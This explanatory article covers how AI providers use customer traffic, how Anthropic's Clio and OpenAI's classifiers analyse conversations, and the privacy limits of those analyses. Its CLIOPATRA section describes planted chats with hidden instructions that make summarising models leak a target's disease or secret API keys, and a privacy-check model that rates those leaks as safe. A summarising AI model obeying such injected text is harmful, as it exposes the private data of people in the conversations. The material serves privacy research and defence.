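# How AI companies use data from customer traffic to test, train and plan products

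## What a provider can see when customers use its models

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. Some providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also build large models themselves. Individuals mostly use the models through a chat app. Businesses often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive text in return.

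A provider usually runs its models on computers it controls, so customers' questions and the models' answers pass through its systems. The provider can learn from this traffic what people want from AI, where its models fail and which ways of prompting them work. It can also learn a lot about its customers' businesses, including businesses it may later compete with. Deployment telemetry is the general term for everything a provider records or computes from the use of its released models.

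There is a lot of it. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), the company counted more than 1 million business customers, and more than 9,000 organisations that had each processed over 10 billion tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Providers count and bill usage in tokens.)

### The path of one request

Tarnfield is a fictional company that sells contract-review software to corporate legal departments. It has no model of its own and pays a provider for API access. A lawyer at one of Tarnfield's clients uploads a 40-page supply agreement and asks which clauses are unusual.

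Tarnfield's software first puts together a request containing the text of the agreement, the lawyer's question and the system prompt. The system prompt holds Tarnfield's standing instructions for the model, which may include several pages on what counts as unusual. Often the request also contains a schema, a template that makes the model return its answer in named fields.

The request includes a secret key. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, usage counts towards a particular organisation and project, and a customer with several can specify which in the request. Tarnfield can also identify the lawyer by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. OpenAI encourages developers to send one so that abuse by one person need not disrupt access for the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* has optional fields for more detailed records, including the end customer's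 name, country, sign-up date and account status, and whether it is a business or an individual.

A provider may run automated safety checks before it sends an answer. If OpenAI suspects a user is breaking its policies, it may hold back the response while it runs more checks, and stop the request if it doesn't pass. These checks rely on classifiers, which are programs that label text, and each label is new data about the request.

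The model then processes the request, and the provider counts the input and output tokens. The model may also call tools. Some, such as web search, run on the provider's servers. Others run on the customer's machines, and for these the provider sees only what the customer's software sends back to the model. If Tarnfield's software looks up the client's earlier contracts, the relevant passages reach the provider in a second request, so one question from a lawyer can easily produce a dozen requests.

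Tarnfield receives the answer along with a unique request number, the processing time in milliseconds and how much usage it has left under its limits. If the request fails, Tarnfield receives an error code instead. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Some features also store files or whole conversations so that the customer can return to them.

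The provider cannot tell whether the lawyer accepted, corrected or ignored the answer unless a later request shows it.

### Content, derived data and usage metadata

Content means the prompts, files and tool results that customers send to a model, and the responses it returns. For Tarnfield this is the most sensitive material. It includes clients' contracts, with names and prices, and the system prompt, which may hold years of legal know-how in a form a competitor could copy.

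Derived data means the labels, summaries, scores and counts that a provider computes from content, such as "commercial lease, German law, user asked twice". With a few million such labels, a provider can describe a market, even though each one reveals little. For its enterprise report, OpenAI used automated systems to classify message content and was able to rank the uses of its API by industry without any employee reading individual business customers' data for the analysis. Finance firms used the API mostly for customer support, while the top use among professional services firms was coding and developer tools.

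Usage metadata covers facts about requests, such as volume, timing, choice of model, errors and spending, but not their content. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets customers look up their token counts by the minute, hour or day and split them by model, workspace and API key, so Anthropic must hold data at least that detailed. The counts also separate cached input (text the system has recently processed and can reuse) from new input. A customer whose requests combine a large cached part with a long new part and a short answer is probably applying fixed instructions to one document after another, as in contract review.

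Content and metadata overlap more than these definitions suggest. OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, including support requests and output schemas. But a schema from Tarnfield with fields named "uncapped_indemnity" and "auto_renewal_notice_days" would show which checks its product performs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, even for customers whose prompts it does not store. The company also warns healthcare customers to keep patient information out of schemas, because schemas do not get the same protection as prompts and responses.

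### What people tell the provider directly

Besides API requests, providers can see the ratings and bug reports that users submit. A bug report can be more informative than a log entry because the user explains what went wrong, and it may also include content. Under the August 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, users of its coding tool, Claude Code, could send in transcripts of their sessions. Anthropic kept the transcripts for 30 days and could use them to fix bugs and improve the tool, but not to train generative models.

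When a lawyer clicks "thumbs down" in software from a company like Tarnfield, the rating goes to the company, and the provider learns of it only if the company passes it on. But when the company's engineers ask the provider for help with a failure, they may well attach the contract clause that caused it.

The other source is the provider's own staff. Model providers increasingly send engineers to work alongside customers and get the models running in the customers' businesses. The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers* puts investment in such engineers by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at billions of dollars. Part of the engineers' job is to report what they learn to the provider. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* in London lists feedback "that changes product and model roadmaps" among the measures of success. Another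 OpenAI opening, *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, involves turning patterns seen across several customers into new platform features.

An engineer who spent two months at Tarnfield would know which checks the lawyers distrust, what the company charges and perhaps which country it plans to enter next. Data-retention settings don't cover this knowledge, so only confidentiality terms and the provider's internal rules limit its use. Executives also learn from customers directly, including about dissatisfaction that spending figures alone would not reveal. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says that cost, which customers never used to raise, is now the second most common issue he hears about from them, after making AI workflows simpler.

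### How the access route changes the view

The same model can reach a user by several routes, and the provider's view differs a good deal between them.

A provider can see the most in its own consumer app, because it runs both the app and the model. It has the conversation, the account details and any ratings in one place. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company is the data controller for consumer use, which in data-protection law means the party that decides why and how to process personal data.

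Business plans such as Claude Team or ChatGPT Enterprise give employees a similar app under commercial terms. The provider's systems still handle the conversations, but when employees type personal data into Claude, Anthropic is only a data processor, which acts on the customer's behalf. The permitted uses are also narrower. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI commits to not training on data from its business plans or API by default, though customers can opt in.

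When a customer uses the provider's own (first-party) API, the provider receives whatever the customer's software sends but can't see the rest of the product. Commercial terms apply here too, and they affect what gets studied. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers used about 250,000 conversations from its chat app for each of two universities, Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it would have excluded a company like Tarnfield, even though Tarnfield's requests ran through Anthropic's systems every day.

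A provider may see no customer content when customers use its models through a cloud reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock and runs them in accounts that the model providers cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Some of Anthropic's newest models come with a condition that prompts and responses be available for human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps that content and does any reviewing, and Anthropic does not receive it. Anthropic presumably still learns how much AWS sells, but it does not get the contracts.

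A product with a cloud company's name on it may still give the model's developer access to customer data. Anthropic also offers a "Claude Platform on AWS", where Anthropic is the data processor and its usual retention policy applies. Google Cloud has two arrangements with nearly the same name, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic, so customers have to check which one they bought.

Some API customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. The provider's machines still have to process the text to answer, so the arrangement only limits what the provider can look at later. Anthropic may still keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and some features, such as file storage, are not covered. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, even when it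 does not keep the text they classified. Providers keep most usage metadata too, because they need it for billing.

### Evaluation, training and product planning

A provider can use this material mainly for evaluation, training and product planning. Evaluation means measuring how well a model performs. The provider might give past contract questions to a model it is considering for release and check whether that model overlooks fewer clauses than the current one. Training means adjusting a model's internal numerical settings so that its outputs come closer to good examples or to answers that users rated highly. Product planning means deciding what to build, what to charge for it and what to restrict. A provider that noticed a boom in contract review might cut the price of processing long documents or launch its own legal product.

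These uses need different data. Training on customers' work requires content, or ratings together with the content they refer to. Evaluation can use content, but a provider can also learn something about a model's performance by counting errors or repeated questions. Product planning needs the least data, because a provider can do much of it with token totals and a few labels, which remain when a customer has refused training and arranged for the provider to delete its prompts. A promise not to train on Tarnfield's data and a zero-retention agreement would therefore protect its clients' contracts much better than they would protect its business plans.

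Suppose Tarnfield sends 40,000 requests a day in January, and a classifier labels 5% of them as being about commercial leases. By July, Tarnfield sends 120,000 a day, and the classifier labels 30% of them as being about leases.

| Requests per day | January | July | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 40,000 | 120,000 | 3 times |
| Commercial leases | 2,000 | 36,000 | 18 times |
| Everything else | 38,000 | 84,000 | 2.2 times |

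The first row contains only usage metadata. It shows Tarnfield growing by about 20% a month, possibly before its own investors have seen the figures. Adding one label per request shows where the growth comes from: lease review has risen from a small share of the traffic to almost a third. If safety identifiers show three times as many end users, Tarnfield is probably winning new clients. If the number of users is flat, existing users are making more requests. And if other legal software companies on the same API show the same rise in lease review, the provider has learned, without anyone reading a lease, that demand for lease review is growing across the market.

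Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, warned in a post that a company selling access to models may be able to infer its customers' scale and "precise growth trajectories" through its APIs. They did not accuse any provider of having done so, but providers do track volume by customer. OpenAI, for example, gives engraved metal awards to organisations that pass 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, according to *Tokens of Appreciation* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on its developer forum.

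According to the same post, OpenAI had no good way to combine the usage of several accounts belonging to one company. Usage figures can also mislead in other ways. Tarnfield's requests would also triple, without it gaining any clients, if it redesigned its software to check every contract three times or moved work over from a rival provider. If a company splits its traffic between two providers, each sees only part of its business. If it buys through a reseller such as Bedrock, the cloud company holds the detailed volume figures instead of the model provider.

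## How conversations are analysed without people reading them

A label such as "commercial lease" comes from a model that processes the text of a request and answers a question about it. Providers use models this way to study large samples of conversations, so staff see counts and summaries instead of what customers wrote. Providers have little choice, because people send AI assistants millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio*, a paper about Anthropic's analysis system of that name.

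Clio derives its categories from the conversations. For their large study of ChatGPT use, OpenAI's researchers instead fixed the categories in advance and had models count the messages in each.

### How Clio discovers categories

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes, which the paper calls facets, from each one. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model answers a question, such as what task the user wants done, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For the lawyer using Tarnfield's software, the answer might be "The task is to find unusual clauses in a supply agreement".

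An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so Clio can treat each list as the coordinates of a point. "Review a lease for hidden fees" would lie close to "check a tenancy agreement" and far from "plan a wedding".

Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard algorithm in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. K-means returns k groups even if the conversations don't fall into k natural types. Tamkin and colleagues think conversations mostly don't divide this way, and describe their types as a continuum. The researchers keep their values of k secret because someone running a network of fake accounts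 could use them to work out how much traffic would escape notice.

Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model receives 50 summaries from the group and the 50 closest ones from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. The outside summaries help the model identify what distinguishes the group. For example, "Assist with high school math homework" is a good name, while "Help with homework" is too vague.

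A model then rates each name and description for privacy. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person, and 5 means it contains nothing specific. In the paper, a score of 3 is acceptable and means the details might narrow the text down to a few thousand people. The scale also covers organisations. A description that pointed to one small law firm would score 2, so Clio would remove the group.

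Because a run can produce thousands of groups, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 similar groups at a time and has a model propose broader categories for them. The model then merges duplicate proposals, assigns each group to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. The size of each level is roughly a fixed fraction of the size of the level below. That fraction is (top ÷ base)^(1/(L − 1)), where L is the number of levels. With 1,000 groups at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the fraction is one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

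At 2024 prices, Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who use Clio for research or product analysis cannot access raw conversations. A separate version for safety work skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

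### How well Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics and had Claude generate subtopics and write conversations about them, producing 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and stayed above 92% in every language. On a similar set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

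Clio scored 94% when the researchers gave it the 20 correct topics and had it sort its own small groups of conversations into them, so the figure doesn't measure how well Clio discovers topics. When Clio had to come up with the broad categories too, the researchers judged the results by eye. Most looked sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology problems. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, since Claude had written each test conversation to fit one topic.

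Anthropic also checked Clio on real conversations, which required people to read some of them. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In a further check of 5,904 group assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

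A model rated how private the text was at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries contained private information, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4. The model had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. The analysis covered ordinary traffic, so it does not show what happens when someone tries to extract private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attempt to do so.

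### What a minimum group size removes

Suppose Tarnfield's provider runs a similar analysis on 1,000 conversations between lawyers and Tarnfield's software, and drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations. (The *CLIOPATRA* experiments were of about this size, with 1,000 public chats in groups that averaged 50.) The groups might look like this:

| Group | Conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
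| Liability and indemnity clauses | 310 | Kept |
| Commercial leases | 240 | Kept |
| Termination and renewal | 180 | Kept |
| Data protection terms | 120 | Kept |
| Employment contracts | 70 | Kept |
| Complaints that the model misread a scanned table | 40 | Dropped |
| Ship charters | 20 | Dropped |
| One client's planned merger | 10 | Dropped |
| Requests to backdate a document | 10 | Dropped |

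The five remaining groups contain 920 of the 1,000 conversations, so the provider gets a good picture of ordinary use. The rule removes the merger group, as intended, because a description of it could reveal that one company is about to buy another. It also removes the complaints about scanned tables, which the provider's engineers could have acted on, and the backdating requests, which might have interested its safety team.

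The table makes the method look better than it is, because small topics often don't get their own group. If the provider sets k to 20, so that groups average 50 conversations, k-means may well group the backdating requests with ordinary questions about signatures. The requests would then remain after the cut, but in a group whose description doesn't mention them.

A larger sample preserves some of the information that is lost in a smaller one. A sample of 10,000 conversations in the same proportions would include 400 complaints about scanned tables, easily enough to keep. It would also include 100 conversations about the merger, which is why Clio sets a minimum number of accounts as well. If four lawyers wrote all 100, a minimum of five accounts would remove those conversations.

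The rule's effect depends heavily on what the provider counts as an account. If it counts API customers, all the conversations come from one account, Tarnfield's, and no group is kept. If it counts individual lawyers by their safety identifiers, the large groups are kept, and together they describe Tarnfield's business. The rule would then protect each lawyer but not the company. Anthropic rules out using Clio's aggregate analyses to study any one customer's behaviour, and Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results.

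### Fixed categories in the ChatGPT study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied messages from people on consumer plans. It sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* states that the researchers did not read any of the messages.

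The messages first went through Privacy Filter, according to a summary of the study on the website Grounding Page. Privacy Filter is an OpenAI model that finds and masks personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. It takes context into account, so it can treat a company's official address differently from a private person's. OpenAI has acknowledged that the model can miss unusual identifiers, and the National Law Review adds that the surrounding text may still identify a person after the obvious details are masked.

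Next, models labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. A message like "make it shorter" is hard to interpret without context, but a single label for the whole conversation would also be uninformative, because some people keep one conversation going for months and switch between topics.

Each classifier had a written prompt and a closed list of answers. One classified whether the latest message was likely to be part of someone's work. Its prompt included rewriting an HR complaint as an example of work and a question about ice and pimples as an example of non-work, and the model had to answer with a single digit. The prompt also instructed the model not to follow commands in the conversation, since users' messages often contain them. Other classifiers sorted messages into 24 topics, rated how well the interaction was going, or matched the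 message to one of more than 300 work activities from O\*NET, a US database of occupations.

Restricting a model to a closed list of answers helps protect privacy, because a model that can only return a digit or a listed topic can't pass on a client's name. Clio's descriptions are free text and might contain one. Counts are also easier to protect with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what results can reveal about any one record. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to Clio's descriptions, while OpenAI applies it to the usage figures it publishes.

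For part of the study, Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to employment data so they could compare people in different occupations. They did this in a data clean room, a secure facility where analysts can run approved calculations on combined data but cannot take out individual records. They could get results only for groups of at least 100 people. Some cells in the published table of occupations and work activities contain an X because too few people fell into them, so the study can miss patterns in small groups, as in the Tarnfield example.

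To avoid reading private messages, the researchers checked their classifiers against human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models. They used 149 conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post about the study. The human labellers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by kappa (κ), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. People agreed so little on whether an exchange went well that their judgements give no firm standard for checking the classifier's.

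WildChat may also not represent ChatGPT traffic well. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and a mix of uses quite unlike that of Anthropic's app. A classifier that does well on WildChat could do better or worse on other traffic.

The blog post's author also tried the work classifier on an invented conversation that was all about work until a casual remark at the end. The classifier labelled it as not work. That label may be fair for the last message but would be wrong for the whole conversation, so the share of messages about work can differ from the share of conversations about work even when every label is right. Clio's results similarly depend on the sampling. Some of Anthropic's analyses sampled the model's responses, which gave long conversations more weight, and others sampled whole conversations equally.

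### Discovery or comparison over time

With fixed categories, a provider can repeat the same count every month. OpenAI does this in a public series called Signals, with figures from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The figures are comparable only if the classifiers keep making the same kinds of mistake. Changing a classifier's model or rewording its prompt can make the figures jump even when people's use of the product hasn't changed.

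Comparing two Clio runs is harder than comparing results from fixed categories, because each run creates its own groups. A January run might produce "commercial leases" and a July run "office rentals" and "retail tenancy disputes", and an analyst would have to decide how they correspond. But a Clio run can reveal a topic that nobody had listed. With fixed categories, the complaints about scanned tables would be counted under "legal documents" or "other" unless someone had already suspected the problem.

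Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tried both approaches on the same data in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for copies of their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations in all. Using OpenAI's 24 topics let them compare the countries with each other and with OpenAI's published figures. But they had to group each country's conversations separately to find that translation between Urdu and English was the largest single use in Pakistan.

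The separate groupings were hard to compare because they had no common list of topics. There were 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. The researchers merged these into ten themes by matching keywords in the topic names, but lost detail. They recommend using both methods. A provider can easily combine them by looking for new topics every few months and adding the important ones to its fixed list.

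### Why small categories come out wrong

A classifier can be accurate overall and still badly wrong about something rare. Suppose one catches 90% of the conversations that belong in a category and wrongly adds 3% of those that don't. On Tarnfield's 1,000 conversations, it would give these results:

| Category | True number | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
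| Commercial leases | 240 | 216 | 23 | 239 |
| Misread scanned tables | 40 | 36 | 29 | 65 |
| Requests to backdate | 10 | 9 | 30 | 39 |

The count for leases is almost exact because the missed conversations and the wrong additions happen to cancel out. The count for backdating is nearly four times the true number because the classifier has 990 chances to add a conversation wrongly and only 10 to miss one. The reported counts also understate changes over time. If backdating requests doubled to 20, the reported number would rise by only about a fifth, from 39 to about 47.

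Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the same problem with one of their classifiers, which sorted conversations by whether the user was asking for information, having a task done or expressing something, such as a feeling or a reflection. It agreed with a human reader on 81% of 194 conversations. For "expressing", though, it found 78% of the conversations that belonged in the category (its recall), but only 35% of those it put there were right (its precision). If it labelled 200 out of 1,000 conversations as expressing, about 70 would be correct. Those 70 would be 78% of the true total, which would be about 90, so the reported share of 20% would be 2.2 times the true one. Many of the errors were conversations in which someone described a personal problem and then asked for advice, which the reader counted as asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their figures for this category as an upper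 bound.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For backdating, this gives (3.9% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%), or about 1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the analyst took that rate to be 3.5%, the estimate would fall to less than 0.5%. Checking 149 conversations, as in the ChatGPT study, would measure a 3% false-positive rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the category's 1% share. To reduce that error to 0.25 points, people would have to read and reliably label about 4,700 conversations.

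## Whether private details can be recovered from summaries

A provider can make three claims about a summary of its customers' conversations: that no employee read the conversations, that the summary contains no names, and that nobody can use it to learn something about a particular person. Each can be true while the next is false, though people often confuse them. Suppose a provider publishes "Users asked about breathing problems in a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer". A model may have written this without any employee seeing the conversation, and it doesn't name anyone. But a colleague who knows the man's age and has noticed his breathing problems could learn from it that he has had cancer.

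Clio and the ChatGPT study both keep employees from reading conversations and remove most names, but ruling out inferences about one person is much harder.

### Leaks of names and contact details

The simplest way for a summary to leak private details is to repeat someone's exact words. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of them. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups. When it described each group by quoting examples, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

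Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a filter that deleted anything resembling an email address, a phone number or a planted string. No planted strings got through, but only 32 groups were left. The filter probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 groups contained planted strings, and only two of the original 52 had not leaked, so at least 30 of the 32 would presumably have leaked without it. However, Mehta gave the filter patterns that matched the planted strings, which it wouldn't have in practice.

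These results don't apply directly to Clio, because its descriptions paraphrase conversations instead of quoting them. *CanaryBench* also counts only exact copies as leaks, so a paraphrase that identified someone without naming them would pass the test.

### Why a minimum group size can fail

A minimum group size hides one person among others only if the attacker doesn't control the others. In the Tarnfield example, the provider required 50 conversations per group and dropped a group of ten about one client's planned merger. Suppose a rival suspects the merger and has access to Tarnfield's software. If he writes 40 similar conversations, the group reaches 50 and the provider releases a description of it. He knows what he wrote, so anything else in the description must come from the other ten. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per group makes this harder, but he can open more accounts.

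*CLIOPATRA*, which appeared in March 2026 and is in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, turns this idea into a working attack. Three researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google built a local copy of Clio from Anthropic's published prompts, so they used no real Claude user's data. They mixed 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection with one artificial chat, in which someone described symptoms and mentioned a past disease. The attacker had to identify the disease. The researchers repeated this for 100 artificial targets.

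The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. They also assumed that the attacker knew Clio's minimum group size, could read the published descriptions and could add chats from a few accounts.

The attacker planted 49 chats that mentioned the known facts, so that Clio would group them with the target's. Clio kept only groups of at least 50 chats, so it would keep this one only if the target's chat was in it. The planted chats also contained hidden instructions telling the models that write Clio's summaries to keep the medical history. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably separate the text they are processing from the instructions they should follow.

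In one version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a description matched the target and mentioned one. The results depended heavily on which models ran the copy of Clio:

| Models running Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

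The paper's headline figure of 65% therefore comes from Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic runs Clio on Claude and wrote the prompts for it, so 17% is the more relevant figure. The researchers used Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be less likely to follow planted instructions. Still, the attacker can be nearly certain of every answer they get. A model that guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of all targets, but an attacker couldn't tell which of those guesses were right.

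The attack gets harder as the number of chats grows, because the planted chats are less likely to land in the same group as the target's. In a test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on the Claude version succeeded against 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Across the four model families, the attack extracted diseases from 163 descriptions. Clio's final privacy check rejected none of them and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. The model's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that many people share an age and gender. That was true, but the attacker already knew who the target was and only needed the disease.

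A person reading the descriptions might not notice the attack either. In a disguised version, the planted instructions made the description look like a request on an unrelated subject that happened to mention the disease. With Claude, this worked for 25% of targets.

The attack also works on business secrets. The researchers wrote 100 artificial coding requests, each with a company name and a secret API key, and recovered 56 of the keys from the Claude version. The requests required the key to appear exactly as written, which may have helped keep it in the summaries.

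### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk. The company was looking into better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on who could use Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough, since no filter catches everything and attackers can disguise what they plant.

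Anthropic has since given outsiders more access to Clio's results and renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote their own questions. Anthropic ran them and shared only descriptions and counts, which it also published. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the results. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question's wording had produced misleading groupings.

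The company also asked a privacy lab at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the testers did not identify anyone, given two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the offer of more. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

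The testers worked from finished results, so they couldn't plant conversations. Anthropic had judged that attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. An attacker wouldn't know when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask. Most planted conversations would miss the random sample, and staff review every description before release.

Random sampling is probably the biggest obstacle for an attacker. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. The *CLIOPATRA* experiments avoided this problem by always including the target's conversation.

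In a later version of the paper, the researchers respond that outside access weakens the other defences, because a research partner, or an acquaintance of one, could know the questions in advance. They accept that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations, but cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale. They think an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

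The audit is good evidence that a skilled reader can't easily identify people from those published descriptions, but it provides little evidence about planted conversations. A higher minimum group size would make planting harder but wouldn't prevent it. If the minimum were 500, the attacker would need 499 conversations in the sample instead of 49.

Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. If a group has 100 conversations, and the published results show 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the one remaining conversation must have high frustration. The company treats this as harmful only if it reveals information about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

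### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result, whatever the reader already knows. Let D be a set of conversations, and let D′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Pr stands for probability, and M(D) is the result of running the analysis on D, which is partly random because the analysis deliberately adds noise. S can be any outcome an attacker might look for, such as a description that mentions lung cancer, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) controls how much more likely one conversation can make that outcome, with smaller values giving stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, such as 1 in 100,000, for cases that break the main limit.

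With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one conversation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.72. An outcome with a 10% chance without the patient's conversation has at most a 27.2% chance when the conversation is included. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including the conversation can't lower that 10% chance below 3.7%. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the conversation is in the data can end up at most 73% sure.

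Planted conversations are much less useful to an attacker if the provider adds noise to the size of each group before comparing it with the minimum of 50. With a standard type of noise (discrete Laplace) and ε = 1, the size changes by at most 2 about 93% of the time. A group of 50 then has a 73% chance of passing and a group of 49 has a 27% chance, so an attacker who has planted 49 conversations can no longer be sure that a published group contains the target.

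Differential privacy doesn't stop readers from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If the results show that most law firms use AI to review leases, a reader may guess that a particular firm does. The reader could make the same guess even if that firm's conversations had never been in the data.

### Urania and the cost of noise

Free-text descriptions like Clio's are hard to protect in this way. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving the model that writes the descriptions only a short list of words. Most of the team works at Google, and one member, Peter Kairouz, also worked on *CLIOPATRA*.

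Urania starts like Clio but finds the centre of each group with a version of k-means that adds noise. It also adds noise to each group's size and drops groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to another model, which writes the group's description. A hidden instruction in one conversation can change at most five keyword choices, and it never reaches the model that writes the description.

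The ε values of the separate steps add up. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, ε was 2 for finding the groups and 1 each for the keyword counts, group sizes and keyword list, for a total of 5. The total for the loosest setting was 17. They compared Urania's results on public chats with those of a simplified Clio without noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in topics fell from 0.723 at the loosest setting to 0.078 at the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. With the noise switched off, Urania scored 0.907, so even the loosest setting lost some topics.

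Urania's descriptions were also vaguer than the simplified Clio's. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model acting as a judge preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But when it scored the two kinds separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that either kind was good.

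*CLIOPATRA* also tests its attack on Urania, with the list of diseases as Urania's keywords. With Claude models and ε = 25, the attacker answered correctly 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, this rose to 65% with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Both settings are far too weak to guarantee anything, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped at ε = 25, but calling a system differentially private means little unless the provider also states ε.

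Google has since used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people asked for images or edits. Nobody looked at an image or an individual prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

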